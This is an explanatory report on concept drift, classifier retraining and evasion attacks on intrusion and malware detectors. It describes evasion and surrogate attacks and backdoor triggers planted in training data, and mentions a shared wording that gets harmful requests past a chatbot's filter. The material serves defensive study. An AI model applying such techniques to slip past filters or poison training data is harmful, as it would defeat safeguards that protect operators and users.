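# Concept drift, retraining and evasion attacks on classifiers

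## Classifiers, drift, retraining and evasion

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. Security teams use classifiers to detect malware, spam, network intrusions and harmful requests to AI systems. Classifiers learn from past examples, but their inputs keep changing after training. Operators therefore retrain them by training a new version on newer data to replace the old one.

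Operators retrain classifiers for accuracy, but retraining may also protect against evasion. Someone trying to get a malicious input past a classifier often relies on knowledge of one particular version, so the attack may fail if the operator replaces that version first. The question of how far this holds, and against which attackers, falls between research on changing data and research on attacks against machine learning. The two fields have mostly developed separately, and studying the question requires terms from both.

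### What a detector learns

A network intrusion detection system monitors the traffic on an organisation's network and alerts its managers to threats. Many systems compare traffic with a list of known attack patterns. They raise few false alarms but miss attacks that aren't on the list, which is one reason researchers turned to machine learning. In *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) built a detector that uses machine learning, which serves as a running example here.

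The model receives a row of numbers called features for each flow, meaning one exchange of packets between two machines, rather than the packets themselves. Software computes these features, which include how long the exchange lasted, the size of its largest packet, and the time between packets. The public dataset used in the experiment has 80 features per flow, of which elShehaby and Matrawy kept 50. Each row also has a label that gives its true class, benign or malicious. One of their three models is a small neural network that passes the 50 features through two layers of 64 units and outputs a single score. Training adjusts the network's weights so that its scores better match the labels. A fifth of the records are held out for testing.

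With only two features, one could plot each flow as a point on a plane, and the trained model would amount to a line, called the decision boundary, between flows that trigger an alert and flows that don't. With 50 features, the boundary is a surface in 50 dimensions, but it divides flows in the same way.

A good test score is a reason to trust the detector next month only if next month's traffic resembles the traffic in the dataset. *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* (2022) explains that classical learning theory assumes every example comes from one unchanging probability distribution, and that streaming data often violates this assumption. Ordinary training does not check whether the assumption holds.

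### Concept drift

Write x for the features of an input, y for its label, and Pₜ(x, y) for the probability of meeting that combination at time t. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, say that concept drift occurs when

Pₜ(x, y) ≠ Pₜ₊₁(x, y).

The joint probability P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) has two factors, and either can change without the other. P(x) is how common each kind of input is, and P(y | x) is how likely each label is for a given input.

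Suppose a company adopts a video-calling tool. Long flows of steady, medium-sized packets become far more common, and they are all benign. P(x) has changed, but the right answer for any given flow has not. Now suppose large uploads at night used to mean someone was stealing data, but the company has started backing up its files to a cloud service at 2 a.m. The same 50 numbers that once would have justified an alert now mostly describe a harmless backup. This is a change in P(y | x), or "real drift", and it makes the old boundary wrong. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a reader of property news who buys a house and starts looking for a holiday. The articles stay the same, but the relevant ones are now about holiday homes.

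A change in P(x) alone, called "virtual drift", can increase a classifier's errors even though, in theory, it leaves the correct boundary unchanged. A trained model only approximates that boundary, and the approximation is usually poor in regions where the training data held few examples, so errors rise if traffic moves into such a region. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026), a study of Android malware covering more than a decade of apps, also allows for this effect.

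*One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) notes that some authors call a change in inputs "data drift" and reserve "concept drift" for a change in P(y | x). Here concept drift covers both, whether the change is sudden or gradual, and whether or not it comes from attackers reacting to the detector. Old conditions can also return, making old data useful again.

### Evasion attacks

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the input to a trained model, not the model itself. The attacker changes a flow that would set off an alert until the classifier labels it benign, while making sure it still does its damage. Poisoning, by contrast, targets the training data. The idea of evasion predates modern neural networks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), traces it to 1988 and lists attacks on spam filters from 2004.

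An attacker's method of evasion depends on what they know about the model. Full knowledge, or "white-box" access, includes the model's structure, weights and training data. The attacker can then compute the gradient, which shows how to change the features slightly to raise the model's error fastest. Some standard attacks take one step in that direction, and others take many small ones. Partial knowledge, or "gray-box" access, might mean knowing the features but not the weights, or holding data similar to the training data.

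A "black-box" attacker, who has no inside knowledge, can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. This is often enough against a model that answers queries, and according to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An intrusion detector, however, sends its alerts to the network's managers, so an outsider gets no reply. elShehaby and Matrawy consider indirect hints, such as response times, unreliable. They also object to papers that call an attack black-box while giving the attacker a list of the target's features. NIST likewise classes knowledge of the features as partial knowledge.

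An attacker who can't see the target's replies can train a surrogate model on whatever data is available, build an attack using full knowledge of the surrogate, and then use it on the target. This relies on transfer, which means that an attack that works on one model also works on another. Transfer does happen, and NIST reports one explanation, that models trained for the same task learn intersecting boundaries. Much depends on the quality of the surrogate's data. elShehaby and Matrawy discuss a published surrogate attack on botnet detectors that assumes the attacker has half of the target's training set, and they doubt that anyone could collect that much labelled traffic by eavesdropping on a network.

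An attacker who knows how a classifier works must also be able to produce traffic that evades it. A feature-space attack edits the row of numbers that goes into the model, but an outsider has no access to that row. The outsider can change packets but can't be sure that the software will compute the intended numbers from them. Many rows correspond to no possible traffic. For example, a packet cannot have negative length, and a flow cannot last longer while the gaps between its packets, in both directions, get shorter. Some features describe the victim's replies, which the attacker does not control. Even a possible change may ruin the attack, because the receiving machine discards packets with faulty headers.

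Attacks on a classifier's features and attacks that rewrite actual programs can have very different success rates. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) tested a Windows malware detector that had no special defences. A white-box attack on its features succeeded every time, while a black-box attack that rewrote programs and kept them working succeeded about 13% of the time. The attackers also knew different amounts about the detector, so the gap does not measure only the difficulty of producing a working file. It is still a good reason to check which kind of attack produced any given result.

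The Android study falls in between. It reset every edited feature to a permissible value, which meant a whole number for a count and a zero or one for a permission. For one of its two attacks, this step undid every edit to the permission-type features, so the success rate on those features was zero. The study rightly does not call this robustness. It also does not claim that the rows that passed the step describe apps that would install and run.

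### Ways of retraining

Gama and colleagues describe updating as a loop. The model makes a prediction, the true label arrives later, and the operator can then measure the error and update the model. The label can take a long time to arrive and be hard to obtain. Li and colleagues note that labeling malware requires either an expert to reverse-engineer the program or a slow test run in an isolated environment.

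Operators differ in when they retrain classifiers. A static classifier does not change after deployment. Periodic retraining happens at fixed intervals. Continuous updating adjusts the model with each new example or small batch. Drift-triggered retraining happens when a drift detector, which compares incoming data or recent errors with earlier ones, signals a change. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) reports 400 experiments across static, periodic and drift-triggered schedules. The drift-triggered models came close to the accuracy of the periodic ones with far fewer retrainings.

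The more common of the two main kinds of drift detector tracks the model's error rate. In one widely cited method, the system starts training a replacement model when errors rise significantly, and swaps it in if they rise further. Measuring errors requires true labels, which malware analysts seldom have in time. Berruz Chungata and colleagues therefore use the second kind, which monitors only the inputs, for instance by tracking the ratio of unusual samples to ordinary ones. This approach can't detect a change in P(y | x) when P(x) stays the same, as with the nightly backups.

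Retraining can use a cold start, which discards the old model and trains a new one, or a warm start, which continues training from the old model's weights.

The next choice is which data to retrain on. A short window of recent examples reflects current conditions but gives the new model less to learn from, and a long one does the reverse. The Android study suggests that old samples steady the training but dilute what the model learns from recent apps. elShehaby and Matrawy retrain their detector daily on a random sample from all the days so far. They include old days because neural networks that train only on new data tend to lose what they learned before, which is called catastrophic forgetting.

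The choice of starting weights and training data matters to an attacker because it affects how far the decision boundary moves. A warm start on mostly old data will probably move it less than a cold start on last week's traffic. Neither an outsider nor the operator can tell from the retraining schedule alone which of the two is happening.

### Fast compared with what

In elShehaby and Matrawy's experiment, the attacker obtains full knowledge of the detector on one day and attacks one or two days later. The detector is retrained daily, so the attack is based on an earlier version. The delay is an assumption about how long such an attack takes to prepare and was not measured on real attackers.

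The chance that retraining interferes with an attack depends on that delay. Suppose preparation takes *a* days, the operator retrains every *r* days, and the attacker starts at an arbitrary moment. If *a* is at least as large as *r*, an update always occurs during preparation. If *a* is smaller, the chance of one is *a*/*r*. An attacker who needs two days will face a daily-retrained detector that is two versions newer. With monthly retraining, as in Li and colleagues' tests, the same attacker meets a new version about one time in fifteen. With yearly retraining, as in the Android study, the chance falls below 1%. An attacker with an automated pipeline who needs only an hour is unlikely to meet a new version even with daily retraining, at least on the first attempt. Attacks that last for weeks are more exposed, since updates can also arrive during the campaign.

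Frequent retraining does not remove the lag caused by late labels. A detector that retrains every night on three-week-old labels changes nightly, which may hinder an attacker, but it still lags three weeks behind the drift.

### Counting errors

The counts below are invented. They describe one detector on one day, and then the same malicious flows after an attacker has altered them.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
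|---|---|---|---|
| Benign flows | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |
| Malicious flows, unaltered | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| The same malicious flows, altered | 630 | 370 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of malicious inputs that the detector catches, here 900 of 1,000, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of benign inputs that set off an alert, here 200 of 10,000, or 2%. On a network with a million benign flows a day, a 2% rate means 20,000 false alarms, and people who get too many false alarms stop reading them. The operator can change the score at which the detector raises an alert, either to catch more malicious inputs with more false alarms or to get fewer of both. A recall figure therefore means little without the false positive rate, and Li and colleagues report their results at three fixed false positive rates.

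The attack success rate counts only inputs that the detector handled correctly before the attack. Assuming that the 100 malicious flows it missed before still get through, 270 of the 900 it caught now do too, so the rate is 270/900, or 30%. Recall under attack is 63%, the original 90% multiplied by the 70% of attacks that failed. This recall can fall even if the attack success rate stays at 30%. If the detector ages and its ordinary recall drops to 50%, for example, it catches only 35% of the altered flows.

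When most traffic is benign, accuracy, the share of all inputs classified correctly, can fall only slightly even as the classifier misses many more attacks. In the table, it falls from 97.3% to 94.8% while the number of missed malicious flows nearly quadruples. elShehaby and Matrawy report accuracy and a score that combines recall with the share of alerts that are correct. They altered every flow in their test set, including the benign ones, although a real attacker has little reason to make harmless traffic look malicious. Their figures therefore mix missed attacks with false alarms and are not attack success rates.

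## Natural drift and drift caused by attackers

A company's network traffic changes when it adopts a video-calling tool, for reasons unrelated to its intrusion detector. The traffic also changes when a thief slows down a transfer of stolen files because the last fast one set off an alert. Both changes are concept drift and can look much alike in the features, but only the thief is reacting to the detector. This difference matters to an operator deciding when to retrain, because a new detector may well change what the thief does next but won't affect the number of video calls.

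### Two definitions

Natural drift is drift that would occur no matter which classifier the operator deployed. Adversarial drift occurs because attackers change their inputs in response to the deployed classifier.

*Approaches to adversarial drift* (Kantchelian, Afroz and colleagues, 2013) is an early malware paper on drift caused by attackers. Baqazi's slides of the same title summarise its definition of adversarial drift as changes that attackers design to evade the classifier immediately or to make later evasion easier. The paper also uses a wider term, population drift, for any change over time in the probability of meeting a given input. A new malware family causes population drift even if its author doesn't know the detector exists.

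In *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, Sethi and Kantardzic (2018) set three conditions for adversarial drift. Only malicious inputs change. The change depends on the deployed classifier, because attackers learn about it before they try to evade it. The change is also aimed at subverting that classifier, so it counts as adversarial drift only if the classifier's performance drops.

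The definition used here keeps only one of these conditions, dependence on the classifier. Requiring a drop in performance would exclude every failed attack and most of the probing that precedes one. In Sethi and Kantardzic's own simulations, the attacker mixes a small share of probes into the stream for thousands of inputs, and accuracy hardly changes. Those probes exist only because of the classifier, so it makes little sense to call them natural. The condition that only malicious inputs change usually holds, but it fails when an attacker plants harmless files to influence the next round of training. The definition covers that attacker with its phrase about making later evasion easier.

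### A counterfactual test

The word "because" in the definition of adversarial drift implies a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Write Pₜ(x, y; h) for the distribution of inputs and labels at time t if the operator has deployed classifier h. Imagine two copies of the same network that start with identical traffic, one with classifier h and the other with classifier h′. A month later, some of the change depends on the classifier if

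Pₜ₊₁(x, y; h) ≠ Pₜ₊₁(x, y; h′).

The month's drift was natural if the two distributions would match for every h′. Most months will contain both natural drift and drift caused by attackers, so the test is better suited to particular changes than to whole periods.

Whether drift counts as natural or adversarial depends on which classifiers one imagines changing. Malware authors often compress or encrypt their files, which is called packing, because scanners read a file's bytes. If one company swapped its scanner for another, malware authors would go on packing because every other company would still have scanners. Packing is therefore natural drift with respect to that company's choice. If all scanners everywhere stopped reading bytes, malware authors would have much less reason to pack, so packing is adversarial drift with respect to the whole market. Both answers are right, but an operator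 deciding how often to retrain needs the first comparison, in which only its own classifier changes.

The test also has a blind spot. It can show that a change depends on the classifier, but not that an attacker is responsible.

### Harder cases

If a new version of Android replaces an old programming interface, developers, including malware authors, have to switch to the new one to keep their apps running. The features that record calls to the old interface then fall to zero in both benign and malicious apps, which is natural drift. A malware author may use the same update to remove another call that a detector is known to flag, and that change is adversarial.

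When an attacker reworks a file until certain scanners pass it, this is the standard case of adversarial drift for those scanners. For a company whose detector was not among them, the drift is natural, even though the attacker was deliberately evading detection, because the attacker would have made the same edits whatever the company had deployed. The file may still get past the company's detector if the evasion transfers to it. Retraining can't make the attacker's knowledge of that detector out of date, because the attacker never had any.

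Suppose someone finds a wording that gets a harmful request past the filter that screens requests to a chatbot. They post the wording online, and thousands of people copy it. Most of these people have never probed the filter, but they chose the wording because it works, and they would have had no reason to use it if the filter had blocked it. The spread is therefore an indirect form of adversarial drift. If people mostly share the wording because it is funny, it would have spread under any filter, and the drift is natural.

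The drift caused by an email worm, which sends copies of itself from each machine it infects, is harder to classify as natural or caused by attackers. Only versions that get past the filter can spread, so after a week they make up most of the worms in circulation, though nobody has edited the code. The drift depends on the filter, but no attacker has responded to what the filter blocks.

Honest users also react to the classifier. An accountant whose large uploads keep setting off alerts may start sending them in smaller pieces, as a thief might. The counterfactual test gives the same result for both. Their intent differs, but none of the flow's 50 features records it.

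### When predictions change the data

The accountant and the worm are examples of performative drift, in which a classifier's predictions, or the actions people take based on them, change the data the classifier later receives. Under the definitions above, adversarial drift is performative drift in which attackers are the ones who adapt, and natural drift is not performative.

Performative drift can occur without anyone changing their behaviour. If an operator blocks every flow that the detector flags, the logs hold only the first few packets of those flows, so their recorded durations are short. A new version of the detector trained on these logs may learn that malicious flows are short, which is true only of the ones the old version caught.

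Under performative drift, retraining may not catch up with the data, because the new version trains on data gathered under the old one and deploying it changes the data again. Suppose the detector flags uploads above 500 megabytes, and both the accountant and the thief start to send files of 400. The operator retrains, the new version flags anything above 300, and both adjust again. The process settles only if it reaches a classifier that still fits the data its own deployment produces. Whether it does depends on how strongly people react to each change.

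### What old malware data already contains

Malware authors test their work against scanners. In May 2025, authorities seized four domains from a group that helped criminals keep malware from being detected, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas, reported in *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized*. The group's websites offered counter-antivirus tools, which criminals used with "crypting" software that disguises a malicious program. According to *AVCheck website used as an anti-malware detection tool deactivated*, by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, criminals disguised a program, checked on AVCheck or a similar service whether antivirus products could detect it, and released it only once the products could not detect it. INCIBE also reports that the Dutch police considered AVCheck one of the most widely used services of its kind in the world.

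A sandbox runs a suspicious program in isolation and records what it does, and several sandboxes accept files from anyone. Graziano, Canali and colleagues (2015) found in *Needles in a Haystack* that malware developers submit their own unfinished work to such services, to test it or to develop a new evasion technique. Samples from some well-known targeted attacks had reached the researchers' sandbox months or years before anyone detected them in the wild. An early submission doesn't prove that the developer sent the file, but it shows that a public sandbox's archive can hold malware from before its release.

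In experiments on dated collections of malware, the decline that researchers call natural drift can include the effects of attackers adapting. Researchers typically train a classifier on the older files and test it on the newer ones, whose writers were adapting to the scanners of their day. Singh, Walenstein and Lakhotia (2012) write in *Tracking Concept Drift in Malware Families* that malware "by design, constantly evolves so as to defeat detection". *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* adds simulated attacks to a decade of Android malware whose writers were already trying to evade other detectors.

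The drift can still be called "natural" in the sense that no attacker was responding to the researchers' classifier, which was never deployed. But this means an archive leaves out the drift that the classifier would cause if an antivirus company shipped it to millions of machines. The decline measured on old files is therefore probably smaller than it would be for a widely used product.

According to Baqazi, Kantchelian and colleagues split a malware collection at mid-April into two periods with 60,000 malicious files each and trained classifiers on it. They concluded that evaluations should respect the order in which files appeared and avoid random cross-validation, the common practice of shuffling all the data before splitting it into training and test sets. Shuffling lets a model train on attackers' later adaptations before being tested on earlier ones, which is impossible for a deployed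 detector.

It is much less clear how much of the drift in such archives comes from adaptation. In *Trident*, Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) attribute malware drift to the "cat-and-mouse game" between attackers and defenders, and one of their results fits this view. They trained on Windows programs that had appeared by September 2019 and tested on programs from the following twelve months. One classifier used only static features, the properties of a file that software can read without running it. Its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alerts that are correct, fell from 0.975 to 0.91. Their own system, Trident, also uses what programs do when they run, and its score stayed at 0.975. Attackers can change a file's static features far more easily than its behaviour, so adaptation would produce this pattern. New compilers and software tools would produce a similar one, though.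 Trident also relies on a language model, Gemini 3, that is years newer than the test files and may have learned about later malware in its own training.

*Measuring the speed of the Red Queen's Race* used trained models to track how malware changes over time, and found that most of the drift came from the loss of familiar samples, with novel ones playing a smaller part. As measured by the models, individual malware families were "remarkably stable". This is a good reason not to attribute every drop in a detector's recall to someone studying the detector. But the loss of familiar samples can also be a response to classifiers. Criminals may abandon a campaign because scanners have started to catch it, or for an unrelated reason, such as being arrested.

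So the evidence that authors adapt is strong, and the share of drift that results from it is unknown.

### Comparing two detectors

The counterfactual test compares what happened with what would have happened under different conditions, but a defender observes only what happened. If slow transfers become more common over a month, the cause could be a new backup program or an attacker stealing data slowly to avoid detection, and collecting more traffic of the same kind won't show which.

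An operator with many sites could get closer to the test by randomly assigning one of two detectors to each site. In the invented figures below, both detectors catch 85% of malicious flows at first, and the operator later runs each one offline on the flows from both groups of sites.

| Recall after one month | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Flows from sites protected by A | 60% | 85% |
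| Flows from sites protected by B | 85% | 60% |

Each detector has become weak only where it was deployed. Natural drift would not do this, because a change in malware unrelated to the detectors should reach both groups of sites and lower A's recall about equally in each. If all four figures had dropped to 60%, natural drift and an attacker who had found a weakness shared by both detectors would both be reasonable explanations. The comparison also needs true labels for the flows that got through, and it is much less informative if attackers send the same files everywhere.

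Sethi and Kantardzic's Predict-Detect framework can be read as a less demanding version of this comparison. It runs a second classifier alongside the deployed one and keeps the second one's output hidden from outsiders.

### How Predict-Detect works

Sethi and Kantardzic explain the idea with two features that are each 0 or 1. Legitimate inputs are (1, 1) and malicious ones are (0, 0). If the classifier uses both features, an attacker who can submit inputs and see the answers will learn that both matter, and will send (1, 1). That attack is identical to a legitimate input, so no monitor can detect it. If the classifier uses only the first feature, it accepts both (1, 0) and (1, 1). The attacker learns to set the first feature to 1, but cannot learn by probing what the second should be. Some attacks will then arrive as (1, 0), a combination that legitimate inputs never have.

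With real data the procedure is as follows.

1. The framework ranks the features by how well each one separates the two classes in the training data. It then deals them out alternately into two sets, so that each set gets its share of the useful ones.
2. It trains a prediction model on one set and a detection model on the other. Only the prediction model's answers leave the system.
3. It measures how often the two models disagree on held-out training data. This gives a normal rate of disagreement, D₀, and its standard deviation, σ.
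4. For each new input, it sets dₜ to 1 if the models disagree and to 0 if they agree, and updates a running average: Dₜ = (1 − 1/N) × Dₜ₋₁ + (1/N) × dₜ. N is 500 or 1,000 in the main experiments.
5. If Dₜ differs from D₀ by more than three standard deviations, it asks an expert to label the next N inputs. If accuracy on these has fallen significantly, it retrains both models on them. Otherwise it treats the signal as a false alarm.

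How quickly the alarm goes off depends on how much an attack raises the rate of disagreement. Suppose normal disagreement is 4% with a standard deviation of one percentage point, so that the alarm goes off above 7%, and N is 500. If an attack raises the true rate to 34%, the running average should cross 7% after about 53 inputs. If the attack raises it to only 8%, this should take nearly 700 inputs. An attack that makes up 1% of the traffic can add at most about one percentage point, so it would not set off the alarm.

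Sethi and Kantardzic had to simulate attackers to test the framework, because adversarial drift depends on which classifier is in place and existing datasets can't contain drift against a new one. Their simulated attacker probes the deployed model, records which inputs it accepts, and builds a larger set of attacks from them. It then discards any attacks that its own models classify with low confidence, to evade an earlier monitor by the same researchers that flags a rise in the number of inputs close to the decision boundary.

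In the harder experiment, each stream contained 100,000 inputs and five rounds of attack, each aimed at the classifier in use at the time. Half the inputs were malicious, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows accuracy over the whole stream, in per cent, for the version of Predict-Detect that divides the features again each time it retrains.

| Data | Never updated | Earlier monitor | Predict-Detect | Every input labelled |
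|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 55.1 | 54.9 | 90.5 | 94.8 |
| Mouse movements, human or bot | 54.8 | 54.9 | 96.8 | 97.6 |
| Phishing web pages | 50.7 | 62.4 | 94.7 | 95.7 |
| Handwritten digits, 0 or 8 | 52.9 | 73.0 | 93.5 | 95.0 |

Predict-Detect needed labels for 5% of the inputs, or 1,000 per attack. A second version keeps the original division of features, so the hidden features stay hidden in later rounds. It was slightly less accurate, and on three of the four datasets it raised one or two false alarms, each requiring another 1,000 labels. The simulation includes no label delay for either version.

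The results are strong evidence that a hidden model can reveal an attack that a monitor of the visible model misses, but they don't show that it can tell an attack from natural drift. In every simulated stream, the legitimate inputs came from the same fixed pool, so the only drift was the attacker's. On a real network, a new video-calling tool might shift features in one set more than in the other, and the two models would start to disagree about harmless calls. The check in step 5 would not help much, because it can show that accuracy has fallen but not why. Sethi and Kantardzic count any confirmed fall as adversarial drift.

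In practice, attacks also make up less than half of all inputs. Sethi and Kantardzic ran further tests with fewer malicious inputs. They made the alarm more sensitive and had the framework choose which inputs to label, with up to half coming from inputs on which the models disagreed. When 5% of the synthetic data was malicious and only 25 inputs were labeled, this gave an F1 score of 0.84, compared with 0.66 when the inputs were chosen at random. Nearly half of the chosen inputs were malicious, against 4% of the random ones, so the disagreements help find malicious inputs to label even when they don't show what caused the drift.

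Predict-Detect assumes an attacker who learns about the classifier by submitting inputs and reading the replies. The attacker may know the full list of features, but not how much the hidden ones matter. This fits someone probing an online service. It fits less well if the attacker has data similar to the defender's, because a surrogate model trained on that data could reveal which features separate the classes without any probing. An attacker who can copy a legitimate input in full needs neither probes nor a surrogate. The method also lowers accuracy when there is no attack, because the deployed model uses only half the features. On the phishing data, a single linear model with all the features was 96.3% accurate, compared with 92.1% for the weaker of two models that each used half the features. On the spam data, the loss was only 0.3 points.

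### Separating attacks from drift by adding noise

Yudin, Reddy and colleagues (2024) included both kinds of input in *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models*. They start with a detector that already contains a backdoor. In their scenario, an attacker has added harmless samples with a particular pattern, called a trigger, to the training data. The samples are correctly labeled, so nothing seems wrong, but the detector learns to treat the trigger as a sign that an input is benign. The attacker can then add the trigger to malicious traffic to get it past the detector.

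The method assumes that such traffic passes the detector because of its trigger, so the decision should flip if noise overwrites part of the trigger. Traffic from a new application has no trigger, so its score should change less, and familiar traffic should change least.

For each input in their network experiment, benign or malicious, the researchers pick the M features that matter most to the model and overwrite them with values from a randomly chosen malicious training sample. They do this 100 times for each value of M and average the model's raw score for "malicious", s(M). The measure is the change relative to the score without noise:

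change(M) = |s(M) − s(0)| / |s(0)| × 100%.

The detector worked on the bytes of each session, and 5% of the benign training samples carried a 100-byte trigger. To simulate drift, the researchers left one application or botnet out of the training data. With Gmail left out and 100 bytes overwritten, the score changed by about 225% on average for traffic with the trigger, about 150% for Gmail traffic, and 25% to 75% for familiar benign and malicious traffic.

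The order is as predicted, but the gaps separate attacks from natural drift less reliably than they appear to. The method worked best with a cutoff of about 140% to 160%. The average for Gmail at this noise level is almost exactly at that cutoff, so the method would count much new, harmless traffic as an attack. The formula also divides by the starting score, so a small shift can produce a large percentage change when that score is near zero.

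When the researchers left out Tinba, a botnet, traffic with the trigger still stood out, but Tinba's own traffic looked no different from familiar traffic. That is acceptable for an operator who only wants to block attacks, but one who wants to collect drifted samples for retraining would have missed Tinba. For Android apps, the researchers used rare malware families to represent drift and took the overwriting values from benign apps instead. Scores again changed most for apps with the trigger, followed by the rare families.

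Tools built for one of the two problems did badly on the other. DUBIOUS, a backdoor detector, caught 96% of the network traffic containing the trigger, but its overall error rate was 32%. The error rate rose to 72% when the unfamiliar traffic was Gmail. CADE, a drift detector that measures how far a sample lies from known malware families, could not separate rare families from apps containing the trigger.

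The study's design limits what it shows about evasion. The attacks depended on a backdoor trigger that noise could destroy, and an ordinary evasion attack has no such trigger. Yudin and colleagues cite earlier work in which evasion attacks also gave unusually varied results across modified models, but they did not test such attacks. The drift also came from missing categories rather than the passage of time. Finally, the defence assumes that its noise will land on the trigger. Two of the three attacks placed the trigger using the same measure of feature importance that the defence used to place its noise, which probably helped the defence. An attacker who knew of the defence could look for a position that the noise was less likely to reach.

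### How the cause changes the response

If drift is natural, retraining on recent, correctly labelled data is the right response, and the main difficulties are the cost of retraining and the delay in getting labels. Nobody is trying to hide the change from the drift detector. The retrained classifier may also go out of date, but not because people changed their behaviour in response to its release.

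Retraining may not work against adversarial drift. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues, 2018) describes attackers who learn enough about legitimate inputs to make their attacks indistinguishable from them. A retrained classifier must then either let the attacks through or block legitimate inputs along with them, and retraining more often doesn't solve this problem. The operator needs new features, such as a program's behavior when it runs instead of the properties of its file.

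Sethi and colleagues argue that the usual advice on robustness can cause this situation. A strict classifier, which uses every informative feature and accepts only a narrow range of inputs, is hard to evade, but an attacker who succeeds must have imitated legitimate inputs closely. A simpler classifier is evaded sooner, but by attacks that are easier to recognise and train against. The better choice depends on how quickly the operator can detect an attack and repair the damage. If labels take three weeks to arrive, the strict classifier looks better to me than the paper's argument suggests, because three weeks of easy evasion is a lot to accept in exchange for a clean recovery.

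The cause of drift also determines which samples belong in the next training set. Yudin and colleagues want operators to retrain on drifted samples and discard adversarial ones, while Predict-Detect recovers by retraining on the attacks themselves. The two recommendations concern different inputs. If an attacker alters a malicious flow and an expert labels it malicious, training on it teaches the next version of the classifier to catch similar flows, so checking the label is enough. A harmless file with a planted trigger also has a correct label, but training on it creates the backdoor, which checking labels cannot prevent.

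A retrained classifier may still miss the attack that prompted the retraining. Baqazi writes that Kantchelian and colleagues address this by wrapping the learning algorithm in a blacklist and a whitelist, so that the system classifies known high-impact cases correctly regardless of the model's output. This is more useful when an attacker is likely to send the same file again than when the errors come from a new backup program.

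When honest users adapt to a detector, treating the change as an attack makes things worse. The accountant who splits up uploads is reacting to false alarms, and a stricter detector will produce more of them. Lowering the false positive rate, or approving the accountant's transfers, removes the reason for the behaviour.

Finally, the cause of drift affects what an operator can learn from past records. If drift is natural, last year's rate of decline is a fair guide to how often the detector will need retraining next year. If attackers are responding to the detector, that rate partly depends on how often the detector was retrained last year, so an operator who moves from monthly to daily updates can't tell from the monthly records how attackers will react.

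## The argument that retraining outruns an attack

An attacker who finds a way past a static classifier can keep using it for as long as the classifier stays in service. *Moving Target Defense for Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (2019) says that a static defence grants attackers "the advantage of time". In *Morphence-2.0*, Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete (2022) make the same complaint about models that answer queries, because an attacker can probe a fixed target until something works and then repeat it. Their system replaces its whole pool of models after a set number of queries, and ordinary retraining also replaces the target.

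The idea is older than its use with classifiers. Operating systems shuffle the memory locations that a program uses, so that an attack written for one layout fails on another, and some defences reshuffle them while the program runs. In *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses*, Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight (2011) describe the hope that the system will have changed by the time the attacker has studied it and built the attack. They conclude that the benefit is often much smaller than one would expect, and several of their reasons also apply to classifiers.

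### Six premises

The full argument for retraining has six premises.

1. The attacker builds the attack from knowledge of one version of the classifier.
2. Building the attack takes long enough for an update to intervene.
3. The update moves the decision boundary near the attacked inputs.
4. The move usually undoes the attack, so the survival rate is low.
5. The attacker cannot rebuild the attack as cheaply as the operator retrains.
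6. Updating opens no equally useful weakness.

The first four premises imply that a stale attack will usually fail. The conclusion that the operator is better off also requires the last two, because an attacker might quickly build a new attack or exploit the update itself.

Some attacks don't depend on knowledge of any model version. elShehaby and Matrawy discuss one that pads packets with random bytes, and they expect retraining to have little effect on it because it doesn't use the model's gradients. The attack is also unreliable, and the padding can make malicious traffic easier to detect. *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* (2024) considers the opposite case, an attacker who has full access to every earlier version and builds an attack from all of them together. If old versions keep leaking, frequent retraining gives this attacker more versions to use.

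**Time for an update.** The premise that the defender has time to update is false if the attacker's tools are fast enough. Evans and colleagues note that, in attacks on computer memory, software can automatically turn leaked information into a working attack, leaving the defender only about the time of two network round trips. Other attacks are slower. One that elShehaby and Matrawy review requires long-term access to the network, because it infers a detector's behaviour from its response times and processor load.

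Changing a system often also protects it more if the attacker learns gradually. Suppose a system has a secret key with 1,000 possible values and the attacker guesses at random. If the key never changes, the attacker needs about 500 guesses on average. Changing it after every guess only doubles that to 1,000. Now suppose the key has four parts with 256 possible values each, and the attacker can confirm one part before guessing the next. A fixed key takes at most 1,024 guesses. If the key changes every 100 guesses, the formula that Evans and colleagues use gives the attacker a chance of about 1 in 1,100 of finding each key in time. If it changes every four guesses, the attacker must guess every part correctly the first time, and the chance falls to 1 in 4.3 billion.

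By this reasoning, retraining should hinder an attacker who probes a classifier step by step much more than one who tries random changes. But a retrained classifier, unlike a new key, usually resembles the one it replaces, so what the attacker learned about the old version may still be useful.

To outrun an attack, retraining has to move the decision boundary in the right place. An update can change many decisions with little effect on accuracy. The share of inputs on which two versions disagree is called predictive churn. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives the example of an old version with 90% accuracy and a new one with 91%. They disagree on 1% of inputs if the new version only corrects mistakes, and on 19% if the two make entirely different mistakes.

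Even churn is only indirect evidence, because operators normally measure it on ordinary inputs. Attackers try to change inputs as little as possible, so altered inputs often lie close to the decision boundary, and a small shift in the boundary could stop them without changing decisions on ordinary inputs. The premise is false if the update changes the classifier's decisions only on other inputs, for instance because the new training data contains nothing similar to the altered ones.

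Retraining can move the boundary so that an attacked input is classified as malicious again, but it can also leave the input further inside the benign region. elShehaby and Matrawy expect most moves to help the defender, because an attack's changes are closely matched to the model's weights and retraining shifts those weights. An attacker can compensate by pushing the input further past the boundary than is needed to evade the current model.

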